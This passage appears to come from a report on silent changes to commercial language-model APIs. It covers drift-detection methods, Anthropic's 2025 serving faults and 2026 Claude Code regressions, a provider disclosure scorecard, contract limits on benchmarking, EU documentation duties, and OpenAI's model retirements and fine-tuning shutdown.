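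By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 through an alias. Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with the model twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed.

### Prompts on the border

In 2026 some of the same researchers published black-box border input tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting changes that needs only the text of a model's answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply.

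Ties are useful because they behave differently from near-ties at low temperatures. The model gives each token a score, and the odds of picking token A over token B are e raised to the power of (A's score − B's score) / temperature. If A scores 0.01 more than B, then at a temperature of 1 the model picks A 50.25% of the time when choosing between them. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in favor of A are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the scores are exactly equal, the model picks each token equally often at any temperature.

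A border input is a prompt for which the model's two most likely next tokens are tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model goes from alternating between two answers to always giving the same one. With an ordinary prompt, the same token stays in the lead after a small change, so the answer stays the same and the tester can't detect the change. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to noise from a small change vanishes for ordinary prompts but grows without limit for border inputs, for almost every direction in which the weights might move.

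Exact ties between the top two tokens should almost never happen in theory, but computers round their numbers, and the rounding varies between requests. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing only the batch size altered the most likely token on 1.0% of prompts for one open-weight model, mostly where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent each endpoint many one-token prompts, three times each at a temperature of zero, and kept the prompts that got more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tested, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. In tests on altered open-weight models, B3IT reached 0.90 accuracy for $2.20 a year, at GPT-4.1 prices and with hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

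The researchers limited the 131 endpoints to those that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive closed models. B3IT also failed on two endpoints where Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. Other providers that hide reasoning would pose the same problem.

The actual monitoring was smaller and earlier, covering 53 endpoints over 23 days. For each endpoint, the researchers recorded 50 reference answers to each of up to five border inputs, then collected three new answers per input every day. They compared the new answers with the reference answers using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share. If a model used to answer "A" and "B" equally often and now always answers "A", the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) =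 0.5. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

Eight of the 53 endpoints changed by this measure. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to the much newer Ministral 3 14B. Two other changes, detected on endpoints for DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have had a similar cause, since Together had redirected DeepSeek V3 to a successor on 23 January.

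*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this kind of replacement "product drift". In "version drift", the name still refers to the same model, but the provider delivers it differently. Customers may find a replacement in a changelog, as they could at Together, but a delivery fault can last for weeks before even the provider notices.

### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (reposted in Willison, 2024).

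In August 2025 users began to complain again, this time with good reason. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each kind needs its own software. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which Anthropic published that September, describes three faults that had arisen in this system.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The router tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong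 server, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

On 25 August a misconfiguration on the TPU servers began assigning high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code came back with syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

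A third fault, in late August, came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens faster, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the single most likely one, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In December 2024, engineers had written a workaround for a related problem that also masked this bug. When they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, the bug surfaced in Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

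Anthropic attributed the whole episode to these infrastructure faults and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The weights did not change, so pinning a snapshot did not protect customers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the API, the company's chatbot and Claude Code among the affected services.

The choice of supplier made more difference than the choice of model name. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms. At its peak, the routing error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. A builder with a second account at Amazon could have sent the same prompts to both suppliers, noticed the difference and switched.

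Anthropic took weeks to find the faults. Its evaluations did not detect them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, as Willison (2025) noted. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, and at first nobody connected the jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's load-balancing change. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic identify the causes.

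Log-probability tracking works best when a change affects every request, so it would probably have missed the routing error too, even with access to Claude's log-probabilities. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, an hourly request would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. At 16%, about four of a day's 24 readings would have come from wrong servers. S would have exceeded the field study's threshold of 1.0 only if the log-probabilities in those four readings were off by about 6 on average, a several-hundredfold change in probability.

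The repair itself changed Claude's output slightly. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and told customers that they might want to readjust top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines a Claude model with a scaffold that Anthropic also writes. In March 2026 users again reported that Claude had got worse. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) judged that these symptoms closely matched what Anthropic later admitted, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis.

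In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all of which the company had already reversed or fixed.

| Dates | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | It deleted old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour; a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up customers' allowances faster |
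| 16 to 20 April | It added a system prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

All three changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the newer Opus 4.7 was affected only by the word limits. Anthropic had changed the software and settings around the model, but not the weights or the servers that run them. Because the changes overlapped in time, the result looked like a general decline.

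Anthropic deliberately reduced Claude Code's default effort to medium and announced the change in a message inside the product. Users could restore the old level with a command, but most kept the default. The company wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". That may well be accurate about the models, but Claude Code users experience the whole product, and Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium effort made it slightly less intelligent. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said that computing power was a constraint across the industry.

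The other two problems got past Anthropic's checks. The deletion bug passed both human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Several weeks of testing had shown no problems with the word limits. Anthropic saw the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. It has since promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version.

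Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API. Builders who called Opus 4.6 from their own scaffold chose the effort level, decided how much old reasoning to keep, and wrote the system prompt, so none of the three changes applied to them. However, Anthropic lists its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same foundations as Claude Code, among the affected products. Builders who used Anthropic's scaffold as well as its model were therefore exposed to changes in both.

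## What sixteen services disclose about changes to their models

Builders would have less need for detection methods if providers told them about every change. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much sixteen services disclose about such changes. Nine of the services sell API access to their own models, and seven host models from several developers.

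The researchers answered 29 questions about each of the nine providers, using only public documentation, contract terms and ordinary API access. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, retirement policies, the link between safety tests and the served model, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. Most are yes-or-no and worth one point, but a few, such as how many days' notice a provider gives before retiring a model, are worth more. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for the two companies without a comparable chatbot.

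One person did all the scoring. A second researcher then audited the evidence, which runs to more than 270 entries, but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. A low score means that outsiders could not confirm a practice, but the provider may still follow it internally. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered its score.

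The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The individual answers are more useful to a builder than these totals, because a provider can make up for a poor changelog with a generous retirement policy.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
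| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names a fixed, callable snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |
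| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Changelogs cover launches and price changes much better than changes in behaviour. The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document behaviour changes for each version. Its text gives four of nine, but the score code in the same sentence gives three.

### Safety tests and the model on sale

Most of these providers test their models and publish the results, but it is hard to connect those results to the model a customer gets. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while API customers can request a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its numbers.

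Anthropic comes closest to linking its published evaluations to a model customers can call. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can call by name. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures aren't measurements of the model on sale.

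Even when a safety report names a snapshot, customers have to trust that they are getting the system the provider tested. The provider's server fills in the model name on each response, and no provider in the sample offers a way to check the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name. Usage policies cover the whole service, so an outsider also can't tell which revision of the policy applied to which snapshot.

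Abraham and Bucknall argue that firmer links are feasible because the host Replicate already has them. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if the files change. Its example code on npm, a registry of JavaScript software, refers to the image generator Stable Diffusion by a 64-character hash. Old versions stay available, so evaluators who record the hash can return to the same files later.

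OpenAI could publish a hash of GPT-5's weights without revealing them, but because the model is closed, outsiders could not check which file its servers had loaded. The hash also would not reflect changes to the router and classifiers unless OpenAI hashed those too.

### The models behind `deepseek-chat`

The scorecard's main example of a name that outlives its model is `deepseek-chat`. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records the following models behind it:

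| Date of switch | Model |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

The first ten are the releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted over nineteen months. DeepSeek made one more switch before 24 July 2026, when the name was due to stop working. Some switches were minor revisions, but others were much larger. V2.5, for example, merged DeepSeek's chat model with a separate coding model, so requests under either name reached the same model.

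DeepSeek announced these switches, so they don't meet Abraham and Bucknall's definition of a silent update, but it gave customers little time to prepare. On 22 August 2025, it emailed developers that the API had already moved to V3.1 (DeepSeek, *Important Update*, 2025). The log's entries for `deepseek-chat` list many improvements but no task on which a new model did worse, although updates that raise a model's average score usually make some previously correct answers wrong.

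DeepSeek gave customers 16 days to compare one model with its replacement on their own tests. It replaced V3.1-Terminus after a week but kept it available at a temporary address until 15 October, according to its *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*.

The company has since done the same with names that look more specific. On 31 July 2026 it put a retrained model behind `deepseek-v4-flash`. Since 10 September, requests for that name have gone to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. Customers who moved to the new name, `deepseek-flash`, got another new version on 17 October.

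### The same model at different hosts

DeepSeek served the original V3.1 on its own API for only 32 days. Builders could have used it for longer through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 30 March 2027 as its end date.

Closed models can also remain available on other cloud platforms after their developer's shutdown date. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists a later date, and AWS set several dates, depending on the region.

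| Service | End date for Claude 3 Haiku in 2026 | Days after Anthropic's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 23 August | 125 |
| Bedrock, most regions | 10 September | 143 |
| Bedrock in Mumbai, São Paulo and three other regions | 13 November | 207 |
| Bedrock in Canada | 27 November | 221 |

Abraham and Bucknall report the 143-day gap and a longer one for Cohere's Command R, which stayed on Bedrock for 338 days after Cohere retired the model on its own API.

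This extra time has conditions. Once AWS has marked a model for retirement, new customers can't start using it, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, and the developer may raise the price in the last few months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 will remain on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic's own shutdown. But AWS closed it to new customers on 8 October, eight days after Anthropic announced the retirement, so a firm that waited until November to look for another supplier could not have moved to Bedrock.

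Hosts may offer less extra time in future. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, the latter shorter than the 60 days Anthropic promises its own customers. GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, so buying it from Amazon doesn't protect a builder if OpenAI retires it.

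Two hosts can also run the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose its format for the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information. Six of the seven scored three out of four on the host-specific questions, so a host can score well without disclosing how it compresses a model.

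### Contracts that restrict testing

If providers disclose little, customers and researchers can run their own tests, but the provider's terms may forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall classify six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. The three whose terms permit it, AI21, DeepSeek and Meta, all scored 15 points or fewer overall.

Only Cohere's restriction is explicit. Its *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) prohibits customers from using the API to monitor "its availability, performance or functionality", or for any other benchmarking. Read literally, this would stop the contract-review firm from running its test set every morning to see whether the model had changed. Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) has similar wording, and the host Together AI also bans benchmarking.

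The other five providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have broader clauses against competing products. Neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's mentions benchmarking, and a law-software firm checking its own supplier is not building a rival model. Counting these clauses as restrictions is therefore a strict reading. They still pose a risk to AI companies, because Anthropic invoked its clause when it cut off OpenAI in 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

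Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. They suggest the safe harbour could require non-commercial intent, which might exclude a business that tests a model only to protect its own product.

A provider can also make testing harder by changing the API. Testers often set the temperature to zero, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and requests to that version that include it return an error. Older API versions reject any temperature except the default on Claude 4.7 and later models.

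### Three triggers for disclosure

Regulators and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score or refusal rate moves past a set threshold, or a dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
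| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

The component trigger would probably help builders most, because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring an effect. With a public log, Anthropic's customers might have linked the complaints of 29 August 2025 to that day's load-balancing change before the company's engineers did. The log would also have included the word limits that Anthropic later added to Claude Code's system prompt.

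Accidental faults are harder to cover. Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug surfaced after a change to the serving software, which isn't among the components the researchers list. A drift trigger could have caught it only if the fixed prompts were sensitive enough to detect it, which the company's own evaluations were not.

The thresholds are also unsettled. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations, and setting real ones means deciding which changes in behaviour matter. Providers could tune their models to stay steady on the fixed prompts while behaviour changed elsewhere. Secret or rotating prompts would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The researchers also expect providers to resist the cost and the loss of flexibility. A large provider changes its routers and prompts often, so a complete log might be too long for a small firm to read.

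### EU duties and the right to notice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and for businesses that build on the models. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out a way to comply. Signatories promise to keep the documentation up to date, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The law firm Kennedys explains in *Transparency, copyright, security* that they must revise it after relevant changes, including model updates, and keep old versions for ten years.

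Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* shows that the Code's standard form has fields for the names of the publicly available versions it covers and for evidence of the model's authenticity. These entries could supply some of the links missing from public safety reports, but outsiders may not see all of them. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* explains that developers should give builders their share of the information without being asked, while the AI Office has to request its share.

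These duties give builders a right to current documentation but don't require the developer to warn them before a change or to keep the old model running. Abraham and Bucknall also note that the rules leave "relevant changes" undefined and focus on the model itself, so a new system prompt or router might not count. The commitments exempt free and open-source models without systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected were on open-weight models.

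The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market.

Any right to advance notice has to come from the contract. In its commercial terms, Anthropic promises 30 days' notice before it raises published prices or changes most terms, but there is no equivalent clause for changes to a model. Anthropic provides the service "as is", excludes compensation for lost profits, and generally limits damages to the last twelve months' fees. OpenAI must tell customers about a material reduction in the service, and they can then leave, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a similar limit on damages. Cohere may change its API at any time without notice, and customers must pay for any resulting changes to their own software.

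## OpenAI's model retirements and the end of its fine-tuning service

Providers give clearer warning when they retire a model than when they change one. When OpenAI retires a model, it emails customers using the model and adds it to a public list with a shutdown date and a recommended replacement. Anthropic does much the same. After the shutdown date, requests to Anthropic's API for the retired model fail with a 404 (not found) error.

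When OpenAI retires a model, customers have to put the replacement's name into their own code. OpenAI advises them to send both models a representative set of requests first and compare the answers, speed and cost. Aliases can stop working too, as `gpt-4` did on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI shut it down along with the snapshot it pointed to. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported the shutdown four days later.

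The table uses the date in each snapshot's name as its launch date. The other dates come from OpenAI's lists.

| Snapshot | Launch | Notice | Shutdown | Notice period | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Sep 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | 181 days | 36 months |
| `gpt-4-0613` | 13 Jun 2023 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 184 days | 40 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | 29 months |
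| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 days | 17 months |
| `gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17` | 17 Mar 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 182 days | 12 months |

Model lifespans seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend. It includes a model launched in 2026 only if OpenAI has already decided to retire it, and the larger GPT-5.4 model had no shutdown date in mid-November. Still, GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, as GPT-4 had been, and it will have lasted less than half as long. Measured the same way, Anthropic's recent models have lasted even less time, with 14 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and exactly 12 for Claude Opus 4.1. However, Anthropic publishes a tentative earliest retirement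 date for every model on sale, so a builder who adopts Claude Fable 5.2 today can expect to keep it until at least 9 November 2027.

OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only half the notice that its policy promises for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case, as Digital Matters pointed out in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The last weeks before the deadline include Christmas and New Year. The deadline was unchanged as of 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

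### Replacements with short lives

The recommended replacement can change while customers are still testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A firm that had spent the summer adapting its prompts to GPT-5.6 could still use that model, but would start one generation behind the newly recommended one.

Switching to a replacement that OpenAI recommends can extend a builder's access by only a few months. OpenAI shut down `gpt-image-1` on 23 October 2026, having recommended `gpt-image-2` as its successor. On 10 November, it announced that `gpt-image-2` would also shut down, on 10 February 2027. A builder who switched on the day of the October shutdown had 18 days before that announcement and will get 110 days of use in total.

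OpenAI shut down its Sora 2 video models and the Videos API on 24 September 2026, after six months' notice, and listed no replacement. Anyone who had built a video generator on them had to switch to another company's model or discontinue the product.

OpenAI's published shutdown dates are not always reliable. In August OpenAI listed a speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, as shut down on 23 July, but its November list shows it as usable until 6 January 2027. Customers had asked OpenAI to keep the snapshot because they found the newer one worse at following instructions, according to posts in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI may have relented, or one of the lists may be wrong.

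### The fine-tuning wind-down

A fine-tuned model is harder to replace than an ordinary one because the customer has trained it for a particular job. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
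| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Active customers can still fine-tune models until January, but they have few left to choose from. In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed five models that supported fine-tuning: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI shut down GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October, and the other three will stop on 14 January. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 the day before the 6 January cut-off will therefore be able to use the result for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on the grades its answers receive, has already ended in practice because it worked only with o4-mini.

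Customers could not have foreseen this in May, when GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another expected OpenAI to give six months' notice before shutting the model down, but it gave three.

OpenAI added to the confusion by telling customers that their fine-tuned models would work until it "deprecated" the base models, a term it uses for the day it announces a retirement. The fine-tuned models actually keep running until the base model shuts down, as a reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* explained and OpenAI's November list confirms. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) also found that old notices on the same page still assured customers that a base model's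 retirement would not affect models fine-tuned from it.

### Why a fine-tuned model stops with its base

If the provider stores only fine-tuning's changes to the base model's weights, as with LoRA, it needs the base model to run the fine-tuned one. If it stores a complete copy, it could run the fine-tuned model alone, but it would have to maintain machines and software for a single customer. Either way, the cost per request rises once the base model's other users have left.

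That explains why a provider would want to retire a base model and its fine-tuned versions together, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 in September 2024 and said that models fine-tuned from it were unaffected. It didn't remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 until October 2026.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models, and its policy is to set separate dates for ending training and for shutting down fine-tuned models. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft post signed davevoutila, gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o, 76 days after OpenAI's. Microsoft promised to run fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models for a year after training ends.

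These schedules did not help most of OpenAI's own customers. Microsoft invited them to bring their training data and train again, but their existing fine-tuned models remained with OpenAI. Microsoft also accepted new fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o only until 31 March 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning service.

### Replacing a fine-tuned model with a prompt

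None of the replacements OpenAI named can be fine-tuned on its self-serve platform. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, it recommended GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano. For the January group it recommends GPT-6 Luna, and Digital Matters notes that these customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported for the company's best model. GPT-5.4 nano will shut down on 1 April 2027, 160 days after the fine-tuned models it was meant to replace.

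OpenAI argues that customers no longer need fine-tuning. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompts are now cheaper and faster.

The prices support OpenAI on cost. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in August 2024, it charged $3.75 per million input tokens to use the result, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. One benefit of fine-tuning is that the prompt no longer has to spell everything out, and the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80% with a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI. Suppose the contract firm had achieved the same saving with GPT-4o:

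- Fine-tuned GPT-4o: 1,000 tokens × $3.75 per million = $0.00375 per request
- GPT-6 Luna with the full prompt: 5,000 tokens × $0.10 per million = $0.0005 per request

Luna processes five times as much input text for less than a seventh of the price. This calculation excludes output, where the saving is less certain. By default, Luna reasons before it answers, so it may produce many more tokens and take longer. Digital Matters warns that this reasoning can also break function calling in older software.

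Some customers fine-tune to get behaviour that prompting can't produce, as well as to save money. One customer on the forum had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give a fictional character a consistent personality because a prompt and document retrieval weren't enough. For the contract firm, the hard part might be capturing the judgement its lawyers show in thousands of small corrections, which they may be unable to write down as rules. The firm would have to run its test set to find out whether a better base model makes up for the loss of fine-tuning.

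Sawers notes that Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon offers it for Claude, and that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. Laurie Voss of the monitoring company Arize told him that a few well-resourced companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while everyone else has moved that effort into the scaffold around the model.

### What the customer keeps

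According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of example prompts with the answers it wants. OpenAI then trains the model and returns an identifier that begins with `ft:`, which the customer includes in its requests.

When OpenAI shuts down the base model, the contract firm still has its marked-up clauses and the separate set it held back for testing. These are probably the most expensive part of the work, because lawyers had to check them. OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good examples, and a training run takes minutes or hours, so training another company's model on the same file might be quick. But the result would be a different model with its own mistakes, and the firm would have to test it from scratch.

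The firm loses the adjusted weights and any checkpoints, the intermediate versions that OpenAI saved during training. It may also lose some of its training examples if it did not keep its own copies. OpenAI's guide describes building a training set from a larger model's answers, and one of OpenAI's APIs stores those answers for 30 days by default.

In its 2024 launch announcement, OpenAI told customers that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". The sentence came from a passage on data privacy and otherwise concerned who owns and can see the customer's data. The claim may still be accurate about privacy, but it was wrong about the models themselves, and the same web page now opens with a notice about the wind-down. It is unclear how many customers are affected, but OpenAI once said that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API.

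### The Assistants API

Builders can also lose a scaffold if the provider hosts it and later retires it. OpenAI's Assistants API let builders define an agent's instructions and tools on OpenAI's servers, which also stored the conversations and searched uploaded files, so builders did not have to write that software themselves.

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would remove the service and confirmed the shutdown on 26 August 2026. A year's notice is long compared with the schedules for its models, and OpenAI provided a guide for migrating to two newer interfaces, the Responses API and the Conversations API. Builders still had to rewrite the parts of their products that depended on the old service. Digital Matters estimated that thousands of live applications were affected.

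GPT-4.1 will work until January 2027, but agents that used it through the Assistants API stopped working in August 2026 unless their developers had rebuilt them. A developer who had written their own agent loop and stored the conversations themselves would have had nothing to migrate at that point.

Fifteen days after the shutdown, OpenAI released a public beta of the Agents API, a new hosted scaffold. It manages an agent's sessions, condenses long histories and can run the agent's code on OpenAI's machines. On 30 October OpenAI changed the API's default method of condensing histories and warned that the change might use more tokens, which customers pay for. Builders who notice the change can turn it off.

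### The Codex models and research

OpenAI gave far less notice in its early years. On 20 March 2023, it announced that it would shut down four of its first Codex models, including `code-davinci-002`, three days later, on 23 March. These models wrote computer code and had little to do with the coding agent now called Codex.

Many academics had used `code-davinci-002` in published experiments. Once a closed model is gone, nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments to check the results, and a researcher halfway through a study can't collect the remaining data. It also becomes harder to compare a new method with the published results, because if the new method is tested on a newer model, any improvement could come from either the method or the model.

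OpenAI listed `code-davinci-002` again in July 2023 among models due to shut down in January 2024, which implies that some users still had access to it after the withdrawal. By then, OpenAI decided which researchers could repeat the earlier work.

Longer notice gives researchers time to finish a study but doesn't make it repeatable after the models are shut down. Chen and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023 relied on `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, both now shut down. OpenAI has also retired every GPT-3.5 model that Ma and colleagues used to test prompts. Researchers outside OpenAI can no longer use a new prompt to settle the disagreement over whether GPT-4 had lost the ability to identify primes. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of its own retirements.

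### Why providers retire models

Anthropic gives the most specific explanation for retiring models in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served. A model with few users still needs machines with its weights loaded, software that works on new chips, and engineers to fix it when it breaks. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones.

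OpenAI describes its model retirements as part of launching safer and more capable models. This rationale has some merit, since keeping an old model running also leaves its known weaknesses open to exploitation. In its April 2026 email, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. A developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread replied that shutting down models people had relied on for years does the opposite. Both may be right, because OpenAI's service could become more reliable while the products built on it become less so.

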